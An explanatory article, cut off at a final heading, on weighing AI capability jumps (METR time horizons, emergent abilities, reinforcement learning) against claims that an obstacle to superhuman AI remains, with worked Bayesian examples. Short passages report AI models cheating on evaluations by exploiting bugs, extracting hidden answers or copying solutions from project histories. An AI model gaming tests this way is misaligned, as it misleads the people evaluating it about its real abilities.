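# How to weigh surprising AI capability jumps against claims that a key obstacle to superhuman AI remains

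## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating, writing software or proving theorems. Forecasting how far and how fast these systems will improve has become its own field, and its central dispute concerns superhuman AI. This means AI that outperforms the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, unlike a champion chess program, which outperforms them in one game. A related but looser term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Some definitions of AGI set the bar higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks.

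People forecasting superhuman AI weigh capability jumps, which suggest it will arrive sooner, against obstacle claims, which suggest it will arrive later. A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is larger, or comes earlier, than informed people had forecast. An obstacle claim is the claim that present methods lack something necessary for superhuman AI, so more scale and tuning will not be enough.

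### The disagreement at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured one of the best-known recent jumps. It rates a system by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. In a table published in January, METR (2026) listed a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). METR also warned on its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the model's true horizon could be much longer.

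Whether this was a surprise depends on the forecast. The two models' entries on the tracker are about 400 days apart. Kwa and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about four hours between the two entries. METR's table of January 2026 gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which would have produced a horizon of about 22 hours. The result was therefore a shock to anyone who trusted the long trend, but not to anyone who had refitted the curve in January. Even a METR researcher underestimated the pace, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already felt much too conservative a month after she made them.

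Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, takes the other side. He left Meta to pursue a rival approach at his own company, AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He told the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models, the systems behind nearly all the recent jumps, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". He does grant that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). At the end of November, IT之家 covered an interview clip on X in which he repeated his claim, under the headline *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), which means that training on text alone will never bring AI to human-level intelligence.

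The same month brought the most alarming evidence yet for the opposite view. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, though it said it had changed its mind about this several times and had no confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

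Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better successors. The article also reports that most people in his community still expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months, and that many premises of their arguments remain hotly contested.

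### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities come from a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets the parameters automatically, in two main stages.

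In pretraining, developers show the model an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the tokens that really came next would have had a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability: a model that gave the right token a chance of 1 in 2 pays one bit, and a model that gave it 1 in 8 pays three. Anything that helps prediction lowers the penalty, which is why a model trained this way picks up grammar, facts, styles and a fair amount of reasoning, though the only exercise is guessing the next token. LeCun puts a typical training run at some 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion at nearly all the public text on the internet. (His complaint is that a four-year-old has already taken in as much raw data through the eyes.)

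Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, a scoring process gives the attempt a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the known solution. Unlike pretraining, which rewards the model for predicting what people wrote whether or not it was right, reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the task, and the model can find methods that no human text contains.

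Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. It notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. How far skill at easily checked tasks carries over to such work is an open question, and much of the disagreement about superhuman AI depends on it.

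### What a benchmark and a time horizon measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A score of 70% is hard to interpret because it depends on how hard the tasks are, and once systems solve nearly all of them, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish good systems from better ones. METR tries to give scores a unit that is meaningful outside the test, called the time horizon.

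METR starts by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then has an AI agent (a language model with tools, running in a loop) try each task six times. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for each task length. One way to write such a curve is

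P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the formula gives one half. Take h as 60 minutes and, for simplicity, β as 1. The agent then has a 20% chance at a four-hour task, and to be 80% sure of success it needs a task of 15 minutes or less. A horizon of an hour is a long way from reliably doing an hour's work.

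| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at the limit of the test |

All rows but the last come from METR's January 2026 table. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, as *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

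The intervals are wide, especially for the longest time horizons, where METR has few tasks. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed human workers on only five; the other lengths were estimates. The trend looks more reliable than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting bugs or extracting hidden answers.

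A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish much faster, so it does not mean that the system works unattended for 16 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who lack a regular employee's background. The system therefore cannot necessarily do whatever an employee does in two working days.

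Ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to estimate the task length at which its agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds it is about 16 minutes. At the same success rate on METR's benchmark, the figure for Mythos Preview is four hours. The two OpenAI estimates can both be right, because the length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on the success rate required.

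METR has been trying to close the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updates its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI systems had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of their designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

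Weighing a capability jump against an obstacle claim means changing a probability in the light of evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives to the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a claim H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for not-H. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which people rarely know.

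Suppose a householder finds a damp patch on the ceiling and thinks there is a 20% chance that a pipe is leaking and an 80% chance that it is condensation. Overnight the patch grows. A leak would make it grow on nine nights out of ten, and condensation on three out of ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so her odds of a leak rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 43%. She should take the leak much more seriously, though condensation is still more likely. If condensation also made patches grow nine nights out of ten, the ratio would be 1, and she would have learned nothing about the pipe, however much the growth alarmed her.

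Likewise, a capability jump counts against an obstacle claim only to the extent that the jump would have been improbable if the obstacle were real. LeCun already grants that AI is superhuman at some coding, so a longer horizon on coding tasks is weaker evidence against him than against someone who had said that language models could never program.

### Three questions that people run together

People often argue about three questions at once and treat an answer to one as an answer to the others. The questions are whether an obstacle to superhuman AI exists, how long it would take to overcome, and when superhuman AI will arrive. The answers are in the sections that follow, in that order.

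Researchers might soon overcome a real obstacle. If they find the missing method within two years, the person who said something was missing was right, and the person who expected superhuman AI by the early 2030s may have been right too. Even if no method is missing, superhuman AI could still be delayed, because present methods might need more computing power than anybody will pay for this decade. Companies or governments might also decide to slow down, which TheZvi lists in *Quickly, There's No Time* among the things that would lengthen timelines.

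The probabilities fit together like this, for any chosen year:

P(arrival by then) = P(no obstacle) × P(arrival by then, if no obstacle) + P(obstacle) × P(arrival by then, if obstacle)

A hypothetical forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an obstacle exists. She gives superhuman AI an 80% chance within ten years if there is no obstacle, and 30% if there is one, since researchers might overcome it in time. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, even though she believes the sceptics are probably right about the obstacle.

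Forecasts of when AI will arrive also need to specify a milestone. TheZvi complains that people who compare timelines are often talking about different things. His own forecast for 2027 is a somewhat under 50% chance of AI that can fully automate AI research. That could come well before or shortly before AI that beats the best humans at nearly everything, depending on what the automated researchers achieve.

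Some of the disagreement at the end of 2026 looks smaller once the questions are separated. METR tentatively found nothing seriously slowing AI progress over 12 months, which it measured mainly on tasks that a computer can check. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence and has no date, so it and METR's finding could both be true.

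## Checking whether a capability jump is real

A jump in a benchmark score counts against a claim that an obstacle remains only if the model's abilities jumped too. A score can mislead because the scoring rule makes steady progress look like a leap, because the model saw the answers during training, or because the test contains faulty questions. Even a real improvement may only mean that the model now does reliably what its predecessor could do occasionally.

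### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In the paper's graphs, scores stay near chance as training compute increases, then rise steeply past some threshold. On one arithmetic test, which included adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that the larger models would fail too.

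One of their cases involved a claim about a small obstacle. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

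### How steady progress can look like a leap

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule creates most apparent capability jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the grader accepts an answer only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises from 11% to 60%.

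| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps out of ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily down the table, while the share of fully correct answers barely moves at first and then rises sharply. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. Schaeffer and his co-authors take p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, so p approaches 1 smoothly as the model grows. They admit that errors are not really independent, but the curves still look much like the published ones.

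Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it looks as if it cannot do the task at all.

The three researchers checked this on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. They scored the same answers by how many tokens would need correcting instead of by exact match, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Under multiple-choice grading, a model's probability for the right option can rise from 10% to 45% without improving its score if another option is still more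 probable. The researchers could even produce jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing a sharp enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models were giving the right answer a higher probability even while their scores stayed flat. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise sharply.

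### What the critique leaves standing

Most people who use AI need the whole answer to be correct. A payroll program that gets one step in ten wrong is useless, so a rise from 11% to 60% in fully correct answers matters a great deal to whoever is paying for it, even if per-step accuracy rose smoothly. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measures that matter for policy are often all-or-nothing too.

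The same arithmetic helps explain METR's time horizons. If an agent has to get every step right, and gets each one right with probability p, it succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This is only a rough model, because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but a tenfold jump in the horizon could come from making a tenth as many mistakes, without any new kind of ability.

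Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against pretraining loss, the average penalty for a model's next-token predictions. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems, models of every size stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 11%. For the two exam datasets, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right option, which can rise gradually, and the threshold remained. Snell and colleagues found the same on one of those exams and on a test of common sense.

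Some tasks have a threshold for structural reasons. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing the scoring rule would not remove this threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows the advice to use continuous measures and still reports abrupt changes. These results show that real thresholds exist, but not that any particular jump on a benchmark is one, which an all-or-nothing score cannot establish.

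### Predicting jumps in advance

Developers can predict pretraining loss well. The usual formula, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it, is

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other values to smaller training runs. If an ability appears at a loss of 2.2, a developer can work out how large a model it needs. The difficulty is that someone must already have trained a model good enough to reveal the threshold.

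Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate the threshold earlier. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They took snapshots of a small model at different points in its pretraining, fine-tuned each on varying amounts of task data, and fitted

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

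Here L is the snapshot's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is how fast the score rises, and E is the loss at which it starts rising. E shifts with the amount of fine-tuning data in a regular way. They could follow that trend back to almost no data to estimate the loss at which the ability would appear in a model without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, their estimates came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. A nat is a unit of loss, and an error of 0.1 nats changes the typical probability of the right token by about 10%. In the best cases, they could predict the leap from models trained with a quarter of the compute. That warning is useful but limited, since the PaLM model that beat chance on Word in Context used eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Larger models had already made the leap on all four benchmarks, so the method was tested only on leaps that were already known.

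Extrapolating from the scores of small models works less well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable curve. Among the other 28, larger models did worse on some tasks, scores rose and fell on others, and some showed no trend, so not all of them were sudden leaps.

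Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may solve some of these problems.

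Work from 2026 has not solved these problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts scores, but says reliable prediction is still a challenge. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) calls the record of such predictions mixed and notes that careful scoring removes only some of the irregularity. It also cites a more encouraging result from 2025, that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, as long as their pretraining data is the same. When a developer changes the data, an old threshold may no longer apply.

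So a failure to predict a jump is weak evidence that something discontinuous happened inside the model. Forecasters miss plenty of smooth improvements too.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Loss thresholds concern pretraining, but much of the recent progress in maths and coding comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it more likely to use good methods it already learned in pretraining.

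One way to test this is to give the model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A test that allows only one attempt would make the problem seem beyond the model, even though the model can already produce the solution.

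*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The maths tests started from pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the paper also tested coding and visual problems. With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better, often by a lot. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition-level maths problems it had not trained on.

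| Reinforcement learning | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's first-attempt score but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Given many attempts at a 30-question competition exam from 2024, the original model solved 23 problems, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23.

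Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a maths answer can be right for the wrong reasons. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems. In a set of easier word problems, the original model solved 25 only rarely. It had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held in coding, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

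The evidence that training adds little is stronger than the evidence that it removes abilities the model already had. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three of the trained models scored very slightly higher than the original model when each was allowed 256 attempts per problem. All six scored higher on an easier maths test, and the clear losses came with longer training.

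Their explanation is that a model can learn only from attempts that happen to succeed. In their algorithm comparison, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, there is only an 8% chance that any of the eight is right. If all eight fail, the common method of comparing attempts with one another has nothing to reward. One way around this is a curriculum, which usually starts with easier tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can enable a model to do things it couldn't do before.

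Longer training may also help, though Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually let the trained model overtake the original. When they raised the number of training attempts per problem from 8 to 32, the trained model solved more problems when tested with 128 attempts at each, but still fewer than the original. In each training attempt, their models gave one answer and received a mark. Yue and colleagues suggest that training models as agents, which can try something, see what happens and adjust, might produce new abilities.

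They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than before, at every number of attempts, after training on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. So a network of that size can exceed the limit they found.

For long tasks, the two sides of the dispute are hard to tell apart. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 40-step task about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 98% per step, it will succeed 45% of the time. The model could already do every individual step, but nobody could have got the finished work out of it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Their test is informative for problems that a model can solve in hundreds of attempts, but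 much less so for work that takes days.

### Leaked answers and broken questions

All of this assumes that the test measures what it should. In 2026, OpenAI abandoned two of the main coding benchmarks because they didn't measure what they were supposed to.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code, and then hidden tests check the result. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one case, the tests required a function with a specific name that the problem description never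 mentioned.

The 59.4% applies only to those 138 hard problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the models had seen test material in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software. The audit did not measure how much contamination raised the scores.

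OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which would normally count as a very large jump. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken problems, and a review by engineers found 249. In an earlier audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent programmer had judged 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable.

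Some faults made the problems too hard, because the tests required things the instructions left out. Others made them too easy, because the tests missed unfinished work. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. About another 25% had other faults, mostly ones that should make a correct solution fail. If nobody could pass those problems, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but a model scored 80.3%.

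Some models must therefore have passed tests they should not have been able to pass on merit, unless the reviewers were too harsh. They may have passed some by correctly guessing what a project's programmers wanted, and others by cheating. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after it caught some models copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

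Even so, broken questions cannot explain most of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The questions were the same at the start and the end, so the models, or how people ran them, must have changed. Much of the rise probably came from real skill, but we cannot tell how much from the benchmark.

### What each check does to the evidence

A likelihood ratio can quantify these doubts. Suppose someone claims that AI cannot fix unfamiliar software bugs, and a model then scores 80% on a coding test. If the chance of such a score is 90% when the claim is false and 10% when it is true, the likelihood ratio is nine to one, which is strong evidence against the claim.

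Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has seen the answers, which would give it a 90% chance of the high score whether or not the claim is true. The probability of the score if the claim is true becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the ratio drops from 9 to 1.8. Even a 10% chance of contamination cuts the ratio to 5, so a high score on fresh, private questions is much stronger evidence than one on public questions.

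Faulty questions can also make an obstacle appear where there is none. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to six points in six months, but so many of the unsolved problems were flawed that scores would have levelled off even if the models had kept improving. A sceptic could have taken the slowdown as a sign that the models were reaching their limits.

If a jump disappears under a smoother scoring rule, it is no longer evidence that abilities arrive without warning, because that rule would have shown the ability improving beforehand. The model is still as useful as its original score suggested, and the result still counts against anyone who said the model would never be able to do the task.

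How much a capability jump from reinforcement learning counts against an obstacle claim depends on what the claim says. If the original model could already solve a problem within 256 attempts, then the trained model's success on the first attempt is good evidence against the claim that language models will always be unreliable, but hardly any evidence against the claim that they cannot discover new ways of reasoning. It would be much stronger evidence against the second claim if the trained model, without having seen a solution, solved a problem that the original model had failed thousands of times.

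## How far a surprise should move a belief

When a capability jump passes those checks, anyone who had ruled it out was wrong about something, but the jump alone does not show what. Someone who says AI cannot do a task because it lacks some ability is claiming both that AI lacks the ability and that the task requires it. If an AI system then does the task, either claim could be the false one.

### Three readings of a jump

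The obstacle may never have existed. PaLM, for example, beat chance on the Word in Context test without the design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed. The obstacle may also have been real until researchers overcame it, in which case the sceptics were right about older systems but are now out of date. Or perhaps the obstacle is still there, and the task never required the missing ability because there was another way to do it.

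How far a surprising jump should move a belief depends on why the supposed obstacle didn't prevent it. If the obstacle never existed, people should trust similar claims less. If researchers overcame it, the time they needed is evidence about how long such obstacles last. If the task never required the ability AI is said to lack, superhuman AI may be hardly any closer, though anyone who thought the task required it should be less sure about what the next task requires.

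Comparing the first system that succeeded with the last one that failed can help explain a surprising success. If the only difference is size, the obstacle probably never existed. If the new system uses a training method that helps with many kinds of task, researchers may have overcome a real obstacle. If it does the task but fails on close variants, it probably succeeded without overcoming the obstacle.

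### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In one well-documented example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even then.

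In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though he won the match 4–2, as Horgan recounts in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. That one game changed Hofstadter's view of chess. He told a reporter, in remarks that The Spokesman-Review printed, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

After Kasparov's 1996 chess match against Deep Blue, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ the following year (Friedel, 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*). In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted his mistake and noted that many people were rushing to say the victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

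Bayes' rule supports Hofstadter against the charge of moving the goalposts. Imagine an observer who is 95% sure that beating the champion requires general intelligence, and 99.9% sure that Deep Blue doesn't have it. She thinks a machine with general intelligence would certainly win, and that Deep Blue has an even chance of winning without it if chess doesn't require it. After Deep Blue wins, her confidence that chess requires general intelligence should fall from 95% to about 4%. Her probability that Deep Blue has general intelligence should rise only from 0.1% to about 4%, because she was more certain that it didn't.

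She could also look at how the machine worked. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, according to the Washington Examiner, and could only play chess. Hofstadter was right to conclude that chess had a shortcut. But he had misjudged what chess required, so his next judgement about what a task requires deserved less trust.

Go was the next game people had named as a sign of general intelligence. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo searched through possible moves as Deep Blue had, but it used neural networks to decide which moves to consider and to judge the resulting positions. The networks had learned from human games and from AlphaGo's games against itself.

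Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, drew different lessons from Deep Blue's and AlphaGo's victories. He thought Deep Blue mostly showed that a program could play chess with methods that were useless elsewhere. AlphaGo's methods looked much more general to him, so he concluded that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. He conceded that nobody could say whether mastery of Go meant AGI was ten years away, since knowing that would require comparing the histories of many Earths.

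### Why overrated tasks fall first

Yudkowsky also pointed out a selection effect. People are unsure how much intelligence each task requires, so they overestimate it for some tasks and underestimate it for others. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones people overestimated most, because those tasks have an easy method that nobody had noticed.

Suppose an obstacle is real, and experts list ten tasks that they think require the missing ability. They have a 90% chance of being right about each task, independently, and AI systems soon master any task they are wrong about. AI then has a 10% chance of mastering a particular task picked in advance, but a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of mastering at least one of the ten. News that AI has done something experts thought impossible is therefore likely even when the experts are right about the obstacle.

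This is a reason to give more weight to tasks that sceptics named beforehand, and to count the tasks on the list that AI still can't do.

### A worked update

Consider someone who gives a 70% probability to an obstacle claim, and who counts whatever produced the latest jump among present methods. She thinks the jump had a 60% chance of happening by now if nothing is missing. To update, she needs one more number, q, which is the chance of the jump if something is missing. In practice, this is mostly the chance that a system could do the task without the missing ability. Bayes' rule gives

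P(obstacle | jump) = 0.70q / (0.70q + 0.30 × 0.60)

If q is 0.20, the result is 0.14 / 0.32, or 0.44. If q is 0.50, it is 0.35 / 0.53, or 0.66. The table adds other values of q and shows what she should believe if the jump had not happened.

| Chance of the jump if the obstacle is real (q) | Overall chance of the jump | Probability of the obstacle after the jump | Probability of the obstacle if no jump |
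|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.5% | 16% | 85% |
| 20% | 32% | 44% | 82% |
| 35% | 42.5% | 58% | 79% |
| 50% | 53% | 66% | 74% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Two people can agree on the prior, on what happened, and on what to expect if no key ability is missing, yet end up on opposite sides of 50% on whether one is. They disagree about whether the task requires that ability, so arguing about how impressive the jump was won't settle it. Examining how the system does the task and testing it on variants could help. It would also help if both had written down q, the probability of the result if the ability is missing, before seeing the result, since a sceptic can always protect the claim afterwards by choosing a high value.

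The selection effect also changes q. In the ten-task example, q is 10% for a task that someone named in advance, and the jump lowers the probability of the obstacle to 28%. If she hears only that AI has mastered some task on the list, q is 65%. That news would be almost certain if there were no obstacle, so the probability falls only to 60%.

How surprising the jump was does not matter in itself. Suppose the jump had a 6% chance of happening if nothing is missing and a 5% chance if something is. Such a jump would astonish almost everyone, but the ratio is the same as 60% to 50%, so the posterior is again 66%.

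In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If the same is true of AI forecasts, people will make too much of small benchmark gains and too little of the rare result that strongly favors one view over the other.

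### Several benchmarks, one cause

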